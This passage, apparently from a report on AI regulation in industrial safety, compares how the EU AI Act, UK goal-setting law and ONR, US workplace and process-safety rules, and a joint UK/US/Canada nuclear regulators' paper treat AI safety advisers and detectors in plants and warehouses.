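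In Case B, the adviser's classification thus depends on what the plant produces. If the plant supplies gas to the public network and the adviser is a safety component, the adviser is probably high-risk. If the plant makes paint, Annex III does not list the adviser, although a wrong recommendation might cause an equally serious explosion. The paint plant may still need a safety report under the EU's Seveso rules on major accidents, and that report should cover the adviser like any other source of error.

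Developers of high-risk infrastructure systems can normally assess their own compliance without an independent body. A company that buys such a system should therefore ask for the test data behind the developer's declaration of compliance, including results for the operating conditions at its own plant.

### The UK, the US and Canada

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act for industrial safety. Its law sets goals, chiefly that risks be as low as reasonably practicable, and leaves the company to show how it meets them. ONR considers this framework suitable for AI and says that the site operator remains legally accountable even if a contractor supplies the system. The approach lets a company start with strict controls and relax them as operating evidence accumulates. It also requires more skill, because neither the company nor the inspector has a detailed checklist, and ONR finds that the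 necessary AI expertise is currently limited in the nuclear sector.

The US regulates these cases mainly through existing workplace rules. Under federal rules for industrial trucks, a warehouse needs the manufacturer's written approval before it makes changes that affect safe operation, which would include connecting an AI detector to the brakes. Chemical plants covered by the federal process-safety rules need a written procedure for managing changes to technology and equipment, and an AI adviser that changes how operators control a reactor should go through that procedure. Neither rule specifies how to measure an AI's error rate.

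Canada's nuclear regulator takes a similar approach to the British and American regulators, and the three published a joint paper on AI in 2024. The paper sorts systems by how much autonomy the AI has and how serious its failure would be. In a passage that Adelard quotes, the regulators suggest countering overreliance on AI with conventional software safeguards, better training, and alarms for questionable performance. They leave it to each applicant to show that these measures work.
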